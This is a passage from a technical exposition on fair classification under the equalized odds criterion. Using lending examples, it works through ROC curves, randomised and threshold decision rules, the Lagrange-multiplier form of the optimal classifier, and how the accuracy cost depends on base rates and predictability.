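Group 0's ROC curve lies below group 1's everywhere except at the two ends, so the overlap is group 0's area. Group 0 already occupies the best point in it. The lender therefore keeps its decisions about group 0 unchanged and makes its decisions about group 1 worse until the false positive and false negative rates match group 0's. Accuracy falls by 7.5 percentage points. Group 1's error rate nearly doubles and group 0 gains nothing, which is why *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) describes the unconstrained classifier in such cases as Pareto dominant,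 meaning that one group prefers it and the other is indifferent.

The lender can worsen the decisions by reversing a random 22% of them. This is equivalent to replacing a random 44% with fair coin tosses, since half the tosses agree with the original decision. It can also use two thresholds, approving everyone with x above 1.27, refusing everyone below −1.27 and tossing a coin for the rest. This randomises 59% of the cases in group 1, including applicants whose chance of repaying is anywhere from 7% to 93%. Both methods give the same TPR and FPR, but they change different people's decisions. The two-threshold rule leaves the clearest cases unchanged but changes about 30% of decisions, compared with 22% for random reversal. Jiang and Dobriban treat the choice of method separately from the choice of error rates. They fix the target rates first, then look for the randomisation expected to change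 the fewest decisions.

Allowing a tolerance reduces the loss of accuracy in proportion to the tolerance. If the TPRs and FPRs may each differ by up to δ between the groups, group 1's error rate can be δ lower than group 0's, and the average error rate falls to 30.9% − δ/2. With a tolerance of 0.05, it is 28.4%. At about 0.15, the unconstrained optimum meets the constraint, so no accuracy is lost.

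Under exact equality, this lender would not benefit from better data about group 1, because the error rate would stay at 30.9%. Better data about group 0 would reduce errors in both groups. If the feature became as informative for group 0 as it is for group 1, the error rate in both groups would fall to 15.9%.

### When a deterministic rule is enough

The most accurate classifier never needs to randomise when there is no fairness constraint, and it rarely does under criteria weaker than equalized odds. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) show in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* that if only one rate must be equal across groups (the share approved, the TPR or the FPR), the best classifier randomises at no more than one value of the score in each group. With a continuous score, any single value has probability zero, so one fixed threshold per group is enough.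 Adjusting a group's threshold can match one rate, but usually not both the TPR and the FPR, as equalized odds requires.

Tang and Zhang state exactly when a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalized odds. Write S for the set of feature values that lead to approval, which may be different in each group. Their two conditions are:

- every group has some members whom the classifier approves and some whom it refuses;
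- for repayers, the total probability of the feature values in S is the same in every group, and likewise for defaulters.

The second condition restates the definition of equalized odds in terms of the features. The first condition, as worded, would exclude approving everybody or refusing everybody, although both satisfy equalized odds, so the theorem is really about classifiers that approve some people and refuse others.

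They illustrate it with a feature that is either 0 or 1, and two versions of how often it is 1:

| Share with feature = 1 | Group 0, positives | Group 0, negatives | Group 1, positives | Group 1, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 80% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Second version | 60% | 40% | 20% | 70% |

In the first version, predicting positive for a 1 in group 0 and for a 0 in group 1 gives both groups a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%. This works only because the two groups' numbers mirror each other. In the second version, the same rule gives group 0 a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, but group 1 still gets 80% and 30%. No other deterministic rule matches both rates across the groups, except giving everyone the same prediction.

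A randomised rule solves the second version. The classifier follows the feature in group 0. In group 1, it predicts positive for a random 68% of people whose feature is 0 and a random 28% of those whose feature is 1. Both groups then have a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. Half of the population is positive, so the error rate is 40%. The unconstrained optimum has an error rate of 30%. It predicts positive for everyone in group 0, where the base rate is 67%, and for nobody in group 1, where the base rate is 25%.

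Tang and Zhang also simulated the second version ten times with 500 records, using logistic regression. The unconstrained model was 71% accurate, with the largest possible gap in error rates, 1.00. A deterministic fairness method reduced the gap to 0.34 at 55% accuracy, and a randomised one reduced it to 0.03 at 54%. Both methods were less accurate than the exact solution, which achieves 60%, probably because a plain logistic regression can't give the same feature a positive weight for one group and a negative weight for the other.

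With a continuous feature, deterministic rules can satisfy the conditions more often, but some of them are absurd. In the predictability example, the lender could approve the members of group 1 whose x is between 0 and 2.03, or below −2.03. This gives the required TPR of 69.1% and FPR of 30.9% without randomisation, but the lender would refuse the applicants most likely to repay and lend to those most likely to default. If approval must never become less likely as the score rises, the lender in this example has to randomise or give everyone the same answer.

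Randomised rules can nearly always satisfy equalized odds in a useful way. Tang and Zhang prove that if a classifier's TPR differs from its FPR in every group, randomly changing some of its predictions can produce a fair classifier whose predictions still carry information about the outcome. The condition must hold in every group because if the features don't help predict the outcome within one group, every classifier is on the diagonal for that group, where TPR equals FPR, and equalized odds then requires the same of all the other groups.

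An example that Agarwal and Deshpande use for demographic parity shows how much this can raise the error rate. All members of one group have the same features, and three quarters of them are positive. In the other group, of equal size, half the members have features that give a 50% chance of a positive label, and the rest are certain to be negative. The unconstrained error rate is 25%. Under demographic parity, the best deterministic classifier has an error rate of 50%, and randomising reduces it to 37.5%. Under equalized odds, the error rate is 50% with or without randomisation, because the first group's identical features make its true and false positive rates equal, and the second group's rates must match them.

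### Coinciding, nested and crossing curves

Whether threshold rules need randomisation depends on how the groups' ROC curves compare. If the curves coincide, both groups can reach any point on them with fixed thresholds, though the thresholds may have to differ between groups. In the base-rate example, a common cutoff for x satisfies equalized odds, but it corresponds to a different value of η in each group. Hardt and colleagues call the ROC curves of x "identical", because the same threshold gives the same point in both groups, and those of η only "matching".

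If one curve lies below the other, as in the predictability example, the fair optimum is on the lower curve. The classifier can then use a fixed threshold for the group with the lower curve, but it must randomise decisions for the better-predicted group unless the optimum is to approve or refuse everyone.

When the curves cross, equalized odds can make both groups worse off. Suppose that half of each group repays and that the lender has one pass/fail test for each group. Group 1's test passes 60% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, while group 0's passes 90% and 40%. Each test misclassifies 25% of people, but group 1's errors are mostly refusals of repayers and group 0's are mostly loans to defaulters. The upper edges of the two areas cross at an FPR of 30.8% and a TPR of 69.2%, which is the fair optimum. To reach it, the lender approves everyone in group 1 who passes and 23% of those who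 fail, but only 77% of those who pass in group 0. The error rate rises to 30.8% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues write that an equalized odds classifier must treat everyone as poorly as the hardest group, but here its error rate is higher than that of either group's original test.

Both groups need randomised decisions here because each test has only two outcomes. If the scores were continuous and their ROC curves crossed at the same point, each group could reach it with a fixed threshold. The set of error rates both groups can achieve has a corner where the curves cross, so the optimum can stay there over a wide range of base rates. With these two tests, it stays there as long as the overall base rate is between 31% and 69%.

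When two groups' curves cross, the crossing is the optimum only if it is also the point with the fewest errors in the overlap. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the optimum whenever the curves cross, but Hardt and colleagues warn that a crossing may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. When the best point is elsewhere, it lies on one group's curve and below the other's, and the second group needs randomised decisions.

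With three or more groups, the ROC curves are unlikely to all cross at one point, as Small and colleagues point out, so at least one group will usually need randomised decisions. Morina and colleagues warn that if the tolerance for differences in error rates is too strict, the only deterministic solutions may be to approve everyone or refuse everyone.

Small and colleagues applied the two-threshold method to American credit scores from 2003 for white, black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The curve for Hispanic borrowers was the lowest at the optimum, so they had a single threshold, at a score of 30, while the other three groups had two. A white applicant had no chance of a loan with a score of 24.5, but a 50% chance with a score of either 25 or 49.5. Black applicants who scored between their group's two thresholds had a 97.2% chance.

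## How do the decision thresholds change under the constraint?

The ROC plot shows the error rates of the fair optimum, but to decide on an applicant, a lender needs a cutoff for the applicant's chance of repaying. Without a constraint, the cutoff is 1/2 in both groups. Equalized odds usually raises it in one group and lowers it in the other. A formula gives both new cutoffs in terms of two unknowns, but it doesn't apply when the features predict much better in one group, because no single cutoff is right for that group.

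### A charge for each gap

Let pₐᵧ be the share of all applicants who are in group a and have label y. In the base-rate example, the groups are the same size, and 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 repay, so p₁₁ = 0.25, p₁₀ = 0.25, p₀₁ = 0.10 and p₀₀ = 0.40. Let s be +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0.

Approving an applicant who repays with probability η lowers the expected number of errors by 2η − 1. It also moves the error rates. In proportion to the applicant's share of the population, it changes

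- the TPR gap, TPR₁ − TPR₀, by sη / pₐ₁, and
- the FPR gap, FPR₁ − FPR₀, by s(1 − η) / pₐ₀.

The method of Lagrange multipliers puts a price on each gap, t₁ for the TPR gap and t₂ for the FPR gap, and approves an applicant only if the gain in accuracy exceeds the total charge:

2η − 1 > t₁ × sη / pₐ₁ + t₂ × s(1 − η) / pₐ₀.

A positive t₁ penalizes approvals in group 1 and rewards approvals in group 0, which narrows the TPR gap when group 1 has the higher TPR. The lender adjusts t₁ and the corresponding parameter for the FPR gap until both gaps are zero.

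The result is optimal by the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the most powerful statistical test for a given false-alarm rate compares a likelihood ratio with a cutoff. The generalized lemma allows several constraints, provided that each is linear in the approval probabilities, as the two gaps are. If a classifier approves everyone for whom the inequality holds and refuses everyone for whom it is reversed, then no classifier with the same two gaps makes fewer errors.

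To prove the lemma, let h be any other classifier with the same gaps as f, and let D be the left side of the inequality minus the right. Where D is positive, f approves with certainty, so f − h is at least zero. Where D is negative, f refuses, so f − h is at most zero. The product (f − h) × D is therefore never negative, and neither is its average. Because the two classifiers have the same gaps, the charges cancel in this average, leaving only the difference in accuracy, so f is at least as accurate as h. The lemma doesn't specify a decision when D is exactly zero, and the lender may decide these cases in any way that produces the required gaps.

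With a tolerance δ, the same rule applies, but the signs of the multipliers are restricted. The multiplier t₁ is positive only if group 1's TPR is higher by exactly δ, negative only if it is lower by exactly δ, and zero if the gap is smaller than δ. The same holds for t₂ and the FPRs. A small increase in the tolerance lowers the error rate by |t₁| + |t₂| times the increase.

### The formula for the cutoffs

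Collecting the terms in η and in 1 − η, and using Bayes' rule to replace the odds of repayment with the likelihood ratio, turns the inequality into

likelihood ratio > (pₐ₀ + s·t₂) / (pₐ₁ − s·t₁).

With both multipliers at zero, this is pₐ₀ / pₐ₁ = (1 − π) / π, the cutoff of the unconstrained optimum. Zeng and colleagues state the rule for equalized odds (their Theorem 4.7) as an equivalent threshold for the probability:

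η > (pₐ₁pₐ₀ + s·t₂·pₐ₁) / (2pₐ₁pₐ₀ + s·(t₂·pₐ₁ − t₁·pₐ₀)).

The likelihood-ratio form is easier to interpret. The unconstrained optimum weights mistakes about group a's defaulters and repayers by their shares of the population, pₐ₀ and pₐ₁. The constraint changes the repayers' weights to p₁₁ − t₁ in group 1 and p₀₁ + t₁ in group 0, which leaves their total the same. The multiplier t₂ does the same for defaulters. The fair optimum therefore still trades off false positives against false negatives at the population's overall ratio, but it divides the weight differently between the groups.

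Since the totals are fixed, the pooled ratio P(Y = 0) / P(Y = 1) is a weighted average of the two groups' cutoffs, as long as the weights are positive. If one group's cutoff is above the pooled ratio, the other's is below it. In the base-rate example, the unconstrained cutoffs of 1 and 4 lie on either side of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86.

Assigning different losses to the two types of error changes only the starting weights. If a false positive has loss c and a false negative has loss 1 − c, the cutoff becomes (c·pₐ₀ + s·t₂) / ((1 − c)·pₐ₁ − s·t₁).

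### Solving the base-rate example

Because the feature is equally informative about the two groups, their error rates match only if both groups have the same likelihood-ratio cutoff. The pooled ratio, 1.86, is an average of the two cutoffs, so both must equal 1.86. The likelihood ratio is e²ˣ, so the lender approves everyone with x above ½ ln 1.86 = 0.310.

| | Group 1, unconstrained | Group 1, fair | Group 0, unconstrained | Group 0, fair |
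|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio cutoff | 1 | 1.86 | 4 | 1.86 |
| Feature cutoff | 0 | 0.310 | 0.693 | 0.310 |
| Probability threshold | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.317 |
| TPR | 84.1% | 75.5% | 62.1% | 75.5% |
| FPR | 15.9% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

The lender now refuses members of group 1 whose chance of repaying is between 50% and 65%, who make up 7.5% of that group. It approves members of group 0 whose chance is between 31.7% and 50%, who make up 6.7% of that group. An applicant with x = 0.5, who previously got a loan only in group 1, now gets one in either group. The lender now applies the same rule to x in both groups, but no longer applies the same threshold to the probability of repayment. The new threshold for group 1 would be right if a default cost 1.86 times as much as turning away someone who would repay, and the one for group 0 would be right if it cost 0.46 times as much.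 The overall error rate rises a little.

If a default cost four times as much as turning away a repayer, the common likelihood-ratio cutoff would be 4 × 1.86 ≈ 7.43. The probability thresholds would be 0.88 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 0, instead of 0.80 in both, and each group would have a TPR of 49.9% and an FPR of 2.3%.

The multipliers themselves aren't unique here. Setting both groups' cutoffs to 1.86 gives two equations in t₁ and t₂, but because the totals are fixed, both reduce to

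t₂ = 0.214 − 1.857 × t₁.

Every pair on this line with t₁ between −0.10 and 0.25 produces the same classifier. Four sets of weights, including the unconstrained ones, show how:

| t₁ | t₂ | Repayers, group 1 | Defaulters, group 1 | Repayers, group 0 | Defaulters, group 0 | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 1 and 4 |
| 0.115 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.250 | 0.215 | 0.400 | 1.86 in both |
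| 0 | 0.214 | 0.250 | 0.464 | 0.100 | 0.186 | 1.86 in both |
| 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.86 in both |

In the last row, each group has the weights it would have at the population's base rate of 35%. The second row has a penalty only for the TPR gap, and the third only for the FPR gap. Because these groups have the same ROC curve, matching one rate also matches the other, so equalising either rate alone would have produced the same classifier.

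A positive tolerance makes the multipliers unique in this example. The TPR gap is always larger than the FPR gap, so only t₁ differs from zero. With a tolerance of 0.10, t₁ is 0.060 and the probability thresholds are 0.57 and 0.38, about halfway to the exact solution. The TPRs are 80.6% and 70.6%, and the FPRs are 12.8% and 7.2%.

### When the curves cross

The fair optimum requires both multipliers when it lies where two smooth ROC curves cross. Suppose the groups are the same size, half of each group repays, and the curves are TPR = FPR^(1/3) for group 1 and TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)³ for group 0. Group 1's features are better at picking out a few sure repayers, and group 0's are better at picking out a few sure defaulters. The unconstrained optimum has a TPR of 57.7% and an FPR of 19.2% in group 1, and a TPR of 80.8% and an FPR of 42.3% in group 0.

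The curves cross at an FPR of 31.8% and a TPR of 68.2%. The slope of each curve at that point is the likelihood-ratio cutoff that puts the group there, which is 0.716 for group 1 and 1.397 for group 0. The pooled ratio, 1, lies between these cutoffs, so some division of the weights produces both. The only such division has t₁ and t₂ both at −0.041. The probability thresholds are 0.417 in group 1 and 0.583 in group 0. If repayers were so rare or so common that the pooled ratio fell outside the range from 0.716 to 1.397, no division with positive weights would produce both cutoffs, and the crossing would no longer be the best point.

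### Where the formula gives no answer

In the predictability example, the fair optimum puts group 1 well below its own ROC curve, at a point no threshold on η can reach. All four population shares are 0.25, and the multipliers t₁ = p₁₁ = 0.25 and t₂ = −p₁₀ = −0.25 reduce both of group 1's weights to zero. The cutoff for group 1 becomes 0/0, and the inequality is a tie for every member, whatever their chance of repaying. Only the equal error rates determine how many of them get a loan, so in practice the lender has to randomise.

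Group 0's cutoff determines the error rates for both groups, so it equals the pooled ratio of negatives to positives. The same happens whenever one group's ROC curve lies below the other's and the optimum isn't at an end of the curve. If the base rates in this example were 20% in group 0 and 50% in group 1, group 0's likelihood-ratio cutoff would fall from 4 to 1.86. Its TPR would rise from 18.8% to 45.3% and its FPR from 3.0% to 13.2%, and randomised decisions would have to lower group 1's TPR from 84.1% to 45.3%.

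A small tolerance still leaves group 1 below its ROC curve. With a tolerance of 0.05, group 1 should have a TPR of 74.1% and an FPR of 25.9%, which the lender can achieve by reversing about 15% of its unconstrained decisions for that group at random. The curve reaches a TPR of 91% at the same FPR. The multipliers stay at 0.25 and −0.25 until the tolerance reaches 0.15. Their absolute values add up to 0.5, so the error rate in this example falls by half the tolerance.

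This contradicts Theorem 4.7 as Zeng and colleagues stated it in 2024. According to the theorem, if η has a density in each group, then for every positive tolerance some pair of multipliers makes the deterministic threshold rule optimal, with t₁ strictly between −p₀₁ and p₁₁ and t₂ strictly between −p₁₀ and p₀₀. The predictability example meets the density condition. But multipliers in those ranges keep all the weights positive, so the groups' cutoffs must lie on either side of the pooled ratio, 1, or both equal it. That leaves two possibilities:

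- If group 1's cutoff is 1 or more, its FPR is at most 15.9%, while group 0's is at least 30.9%.
- If group 1's cutoff is 1 or less, its TPR is at least 84.1%, while group 0's is at most 69.1%.

Either way, one of the gaps is at least 15 percentage points. For any tolerance below that, no rule of the theorem's form satisfies the constraint, so none can be optimal.

The error comes from the appendix (B.1), which divides the problem into seven cases according to which limits bind and in which direction. It proves that suitable multipliers exist when group 1 has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR, and treats the remaining cases as similar. Some of them differ, because when one group has the higher TPR and the lower FPR, as group 1 does here, both of its weights shrink and can reach zero together. The appendix also removes two corner pairs from the range of multipliers, evidently the pair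 that makes every case in group 1 a tie (printed with its coordinates swapped) and the corresponding pair for group 0. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, which adds Kevin Jiang as an author, still lists equalized odds among its characterisations.

The theorem needs only a small correction. Suitable multipliers exist for every positive tolerance because refusing everyone satisfies both limits with strict inequality, which is a standard sufficient condition. If η has a density in each group, fixed thresholds are optimal when the multipliers lie strictly inside the stated ranges. Otherwise, the multipliers form one of the two corner pairs, and every case in one of the groups is a tie.

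Some other papers state the result with more qualifications. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) proves that the optimum under a broad class of linear constraints is a threshold for each group "with (possible) randomization at the thresholds", and notes that the randomisation is sometimes necessary. With a coarse score, this means randomising the decisions for everyone at one score level, and in the corner case for the whole group. *FaiREE* (2022), which develops a method with guarantees for finite samples, establishes its characterisation of the optimum only for some pair of tolerances no larger than the pair requested. This qualification doesn't make thresholds sufficient in the predictability example, because group 1 needs randomised decisions for every pair of tolerances below 0.15.

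### Equal opportunity and demographic parity

A criterion with one constraint has one multiplier, and the formula becomes simpler. The probability thresholds are

- pₐ₁ / (2pₐ₁ − s·t) for equal opportunity,
- (pₐ₀ + s·t) / (2pₐ₀ + s·t) for equal FPRs alone, which Zeng and colleagues call predictive equality, and
- 1/2 + s·t / (2pₐ) for demographic parity, where pₐ is the group's share of the population.

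The first two formulas are the equalized odds formula with t₂ or t₁ set to zero. The formula for demographic parity is different because it adjusts the value of every approval in a group by the same amount, whether or not the applicant is likely to repay. If the two groups are equally large, demographic parity therefore puts one threshold as far above 1/2 as the other is below it.

| Example and criterion | Thresholds, groups 1 and 0 | TPR, groups 1 and 0 | FPR, groups 1 and 0 |
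|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates: equalized odds or equal opportunity | 0.65 and 0.317 | 75.5% and 75.5% | 9.5% and 9.5% |
| Base rates: demographic parity | 0.82 and 0.18 | 59.1% and 85.9% | 3.8% and 17.8% |
| Predictability: equalized odds | none and 0.50 | 69.1% and 69.1% | 30.9% and 30.9% |
| Predictability: equal opportunity | 0.60 and 0.43 | 78.6% and 78.6% | 11.4% and 41.8% |
| Predictability: demographic parity | 0.50 and 0.50 | 84.1% and 69.1% | 15.9% and 30.9% |

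With different base rates, demographic parity moves the thresholds in the same directions as equalized odds but about twice as far. This reverses the gaps between the groups, so repayers in group 1 are less likely to get a loan than repayers in the other group. In the predictability example, demographic parity changes nothing because the unconstrained optimum already approves half of each group.

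Equal opportunity works worst where equalized odds needs randomisation. The lender can equalise the TPRs with fixed thresholds by being stricter with group 1 and more lenient with group 0, but group 0 already had the higher FPR, so the FPR gap doubles from 15 to 30 percentage points. Equal opportunity avoids randomisation, as Hardt and colleagues point out, but in this example defaulters in group 0 are almost four times as likely to get a loan as those in group 1.

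### How the rule was worked out

Threshold rules for a single fairness constraint came first. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that the best policy under demographic parity or equal false positive rates applies a separate risk threshold to each group. Menon and Williamson used a Lagrange multiplier to derive the thresholds for demographic parity and equal opportunity, with any ratio of error costs. They also covered classifiers that don't use group membership as an input, for which the threshold varies from person to person.

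The optimal rule for equalized odds took longer to derive because it needs two multipliers. The *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gave a rule for two groups, under an assumption about how η is distributed. The rule recalibrates the unconstrained classifier using two parameters, and setting one of them to zero recovers the rule for equal opportunity. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) then characterised optimal classifiers at any chosen level of disparity, randomising cases exactly on the threshold. It was the forerunner of the 2024 paper that contains Theorem 4.7.

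Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, describe the optimum as the unconstrained classifier with some decisions reversed. They give each person a "bias score" for each constraint. In the notation used here, the score is the person's contribution to the gap divided by 2η − 1, so it is large when the original decision widens the gap and both decisions are almost equally likely to be correct. The fair optimum multiplies the scores by t₁ and t₂, adds them, and reverses the original decision if the sum exceeds 1.

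With t₁ = 0.115 and t₂ = 0 in the base-rate example, a member of group 1 with x = 0.2 has a 60% chance of repaying and a sum of 1.4, so the lender withdraws the approval. At x = 0.5 the sum is 0.73 and the approval stands. A member of group 0 with x = 0.5 has a sum of 2.4, so the lender changes the refusal to an approval. This rule is the inequality with the two charges, divided through by 2η − 1, and this form shows directly whose decisions the constraint changes.

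*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) extends the approach to several sensitive attributes at once, such as race and sex. The thresholds depend on a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person belongs to each combination of label and attributes. The framework can handle equalized odds.

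## How does the accuracy cost depend on base rates?

The accuracy cost is the error rate of the fair optimum minus that of the unconstrained optimum. It is 1.2 percentage points in the base-rate example, where the groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and 7.5 points in the predictability example, where the feature is less informative about one group. Unequal base rates move each group along its own ROC curve, away from the point with the fewest errors for that group, while unequal predictability usually moves one group below its curve.

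### Separating the two costs

The lender can get from the unconstrained optimum to the fair optimum in two steps. First, it replaces each group's own likelihood-ratio cutoff, (1 − π)/π, with the pooled ratio of negatives to positives. Both groups stay on their ROC curves but move away from their most accurate points, so errors can only increase. This increase is the base-rate cost. If the base rates are equal, each group's own cutoff equals the pooled ratio, so this cost is zero.

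The lender then moves both groups to the fair optimum, and the resulting change in the error rate is the predictability cost. If the ROC curves coincide, the pooled cutoff has already put both groups at the same point, the fair optimum, so this cost is zero. The conditions under which Sharma and colleagues found no trade-off for normally distributed features divide in the same way, with two making the ROC curves coincide and the third equalising the base rates.

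Suppose that the groups have different base rates, 50% and 20%, and that the feature is also less informative about group 0, with means of +0.5 and −0.5 instead of +1 and −1.

| | Error, group 1 | Error, group 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 15.9% | 18.6% | 17.2% |
| Pooled cutoff in both groups | 17.0% | 21.5% | 19.2% |
| Fair optimum | 33.9% | 21.5% | 27.7% |

The base-rate cost is 2.0 points and the predictability cost is 8.5. Their total of 10.5 points is more than the two original examples' combined cost of 8.7, so the effects are not additive.

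This division is less clear in some cases. When smooth ROC curves cross, both groups may stay on their curves even though the whole cost comes from the curves' different shapes. This happens in the crossing-curves example with equal base rates, where the cost is 1.0 point. When base rates and curves both differ, the predictability cost can be negative, because moving to the fair optimum can recover some of the accuracy lost to the pooled cutoff.

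Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, isolate the effect of predictability by assuming equal base rates. They use Chernoff information, which approximates the exponent of the lowest possible error rate, to measure how well the features separate a group's positives from its negatives. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, it is the squared standardised distance between the means, divided by 8. In the predictability example, this is 0.5 for group 1 and 0.125 for group 0. They show that if the groups' values differ, imposing a group fairness criterion on the best classifiers worsens the error exponent of at least one group. They attribute the difference to noisier measurement of the disadvantaged group and work out when collecting more features would help. Their main criterion is equal opportunity, which reduces accuracy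 much less than equalized odds does in this example.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, made one group harder to predict by deleting data. In the Adult and COMPAS datasets, they deleted 10% of one group's feature values and 10%, 50% or 70% of the other's. Their estimate of the best accuracy attainable under equalized odds fell as they deleted more of the second group's values.

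### The cost at different base rates

The next table uses the base-rate example again, in which the feature is equally informative about both groups. Group 1's base rate stays at 50% while group 0's varies. Each cell shows the error rate of the optimal unconstrained classifier, followed by that of the optimal fair classifier.

| Base rate, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Error, group 0 | Average error | Accuracy cost (points) |
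|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% → 15.9% | 15.9% → 15.9% | 15.9% → 15.9% | 0 |
| 35% | 15.9% → 16.1% | 14.8% → 15.0% | 15.3% → 15.6% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 15.9% → 17.0% | 11.2% → 12.5% | 13.5% → 14.8% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 15.9% → 18.6% | 4.0% → 8.1% | 10.0% → 13.3% | 3.4 |

A short formula explains these numbers. Let e(π) be the lowest error rate possible for a group with this ROC curve and a base rate of π. Under equalized odds, the groups share one TPR and one FPR, so the lender's overall error rate is the same as for a single group with the pooled base rate, π̄. The accuracy cost is therefore

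e(π̄) − (average of e(π₁) and e(π₀), weighted by group size).

When two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, the optimal fair classifier has an error rate of 14.8%, the same as for a single group with a base rate of 35%.

The cost can't be negative because e is concave. At any fixed point on the ROC curve, the error rate is linear in the base rate, and e is the lowest of these lines at each base rate. Its value at the average base rate is therefore at least the average of its values at the two groups' base rates. The cost is zero only if e is a straight line between those base rates, which can happen when a coarse score has the same best cutoff for both groups.

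The accuracy cost grows a little faster than the square of the gap between the groups' base rates. Doubling the gap from 15 to 30 percentage points multiplies the cost by 4.4, and tripling it to 45 points multiplies the cost by 12. The cost also depends on the level of the base rates. With a 30-point gap, equalized odds lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points when the base rates are 65% and 35%, by 1.2 when they are 50% and 20%, and by 1.5 when they are 40% and 10%.

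In this example, the accuracy cost equals the accuracy a lender gains by knowing the applicant's group. The optimal fair classifier applies the same cutoff to x in both groups, which is also the most accurate rule for a lender who doesn't know the group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Corbett-Davies and Goel with a similar general rule, that the cost is small when group membership adds little predictive information to the other features and large when it adds a lot. The rule can fail when predictability differs between groups. In the predictability example, knowing the group changes none of the unconstrained decisions, but equalized odds still lowers accuracy by 7.5 points.

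### Who bears the cost

When base rates differ and the optimum changes, both groups end up with more errors, because each moves away from the point that minimizes its own errors. Some people still gain. For example, with a 5% base rate in group 0, the constraint raises that group's TPR from 32% to 70% and its FPR from 0.7% to 6.9%. Among 10,000 applicants from the group, the lender approves about 190 more of the 500 repayers, but also about 590 more of the 9,500 defaulters. The group's error rate is then 8.1%, compared with 5% if the lender refused everyone in the group.

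Menon and Williamson calculate the accuracy cost of demographic parity or equal opportunity from the decisions that the constraint changes. Reversing a decision about someone with probability η of repaying adds |2η − 1| expected errors, so the cost is the sum of these amounts over everyone whose decision changes, divided by the size of the population. The same calculation works for equalized odds. With base rates of 50% and 20%, equalized odds reverses 7.1% of all decisions, mostly those where η is near 1/2. About 59% of the new decisions are wrong, compared with 41% of the ones they replace.

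When the groups differ in size, the smaller group accounts for most of the accuracy loss caused by the difference in base rates. If group 0, with its 20% base rate, makes up 10% of applicants, the overall loss drops to 0.4 points, because the pooled cutoff is close to the one group 1 would have on its own. But group 0's error rate rises from 11.2% to 15.0%, while group 1's rises by less than 0.05 points. If group 1 is the 10% minority instead, its error rate rises from 15.9% to 20.0%, and the overall loss is 0.5 points.

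A small group can have a far larger effect when it is the harder one to predict. In the predictability example, exact equality raises group 1's error rate by 15 points regardless of group sizes. If group 0 makes up 10% of applicants, the other 90% face the higher error rate, so overall accuracy falls by 13.5 points.

### Better features and unequal error costs

Better features can at first increase the accuracy lost because of unequal base rates, but they eventually reduce it. In the table below, the distance between the means for repayers and defaulters varies, measured in standard deviations, while the base rates stay at 50% and 20%.

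| Distance between means | Unconstrained error | Fair error | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless feature) | 35.0% | 35.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30.1% | 33.8% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 24.7% | 27.7% | 3.0 |
| 2 (the original example) | 13.5% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 6.3% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.1 |
| Perfect prediction | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Equalized odds has no accuracy cost when the feature is useless, because the lender can do no better than refuse everyone, which satisfies the constraint. It also has no cost when the feature is perfect, because the lender makes no mistakes in either group. The cost peaks at about 3.8 points, when the means are a little over half a standard deviation apart. The feature is then too weak to overcome the difference in base rates, so the unconstrained optimum relies heavily on group membership. When the means are 0.5 standard deviations apart, equalized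 odds removes about three quarters of the unconstrained optimum's improvement over refusing everyone.

Weighting the two mistakes unequally changes the size of the loss from the constraint but not its source. If turning away a repayer counts as a loss of 1 and a default as a loss of 4, the constraint raises the expected loss per 100 applicants in the original example from 21.9 to 23.4, or 7%. When the two mistakes count equally, the constraint raises errors by 9%. If turning away a repayer instead counts four times as much as a default, the loss rises by 9%. As defaults become extremely expensive, the lender refuses nearly everyone in both groups with or without the constraint, so the difference in loss shrinks towards zero.

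### Comparison with weaker and older criteria

Equal opportunity and demographic parity can cost much more or much less than equalized odds, depending on how the groups differ.

| Example | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates of 50% and 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Base rates of 50% and 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Base rates of 50% and 5% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 13.8 |
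| Unequal predictability | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

*Accuracy cost in percentage points; the two groups are the same size.*

When the ROC curves coincide, equal opportunity and equalized odds lead to the same classifier, so they lose the same amount of accuracy. Demographic parity loses about four to six times as much. It has to offset the difference in base rates by giving the groups different error rates, which puts them at different points on the shared curve. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) illustrates this by requiring a 30% approval rate in two groups with the same ROC curve but different base rates.

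When predictability differs between groups, the order reverses. Demographic parity does not reduce accuracy because it changes no decisions, and equal opportunity needs only a modest change to the thresholds.

### Tightening the tolerance

Most of the saving from a positive tolerance comes from the first small departure from exact equality. These are the costs in the original base-rate example:

| Tolerance (δ) | 0.221 or more | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
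|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
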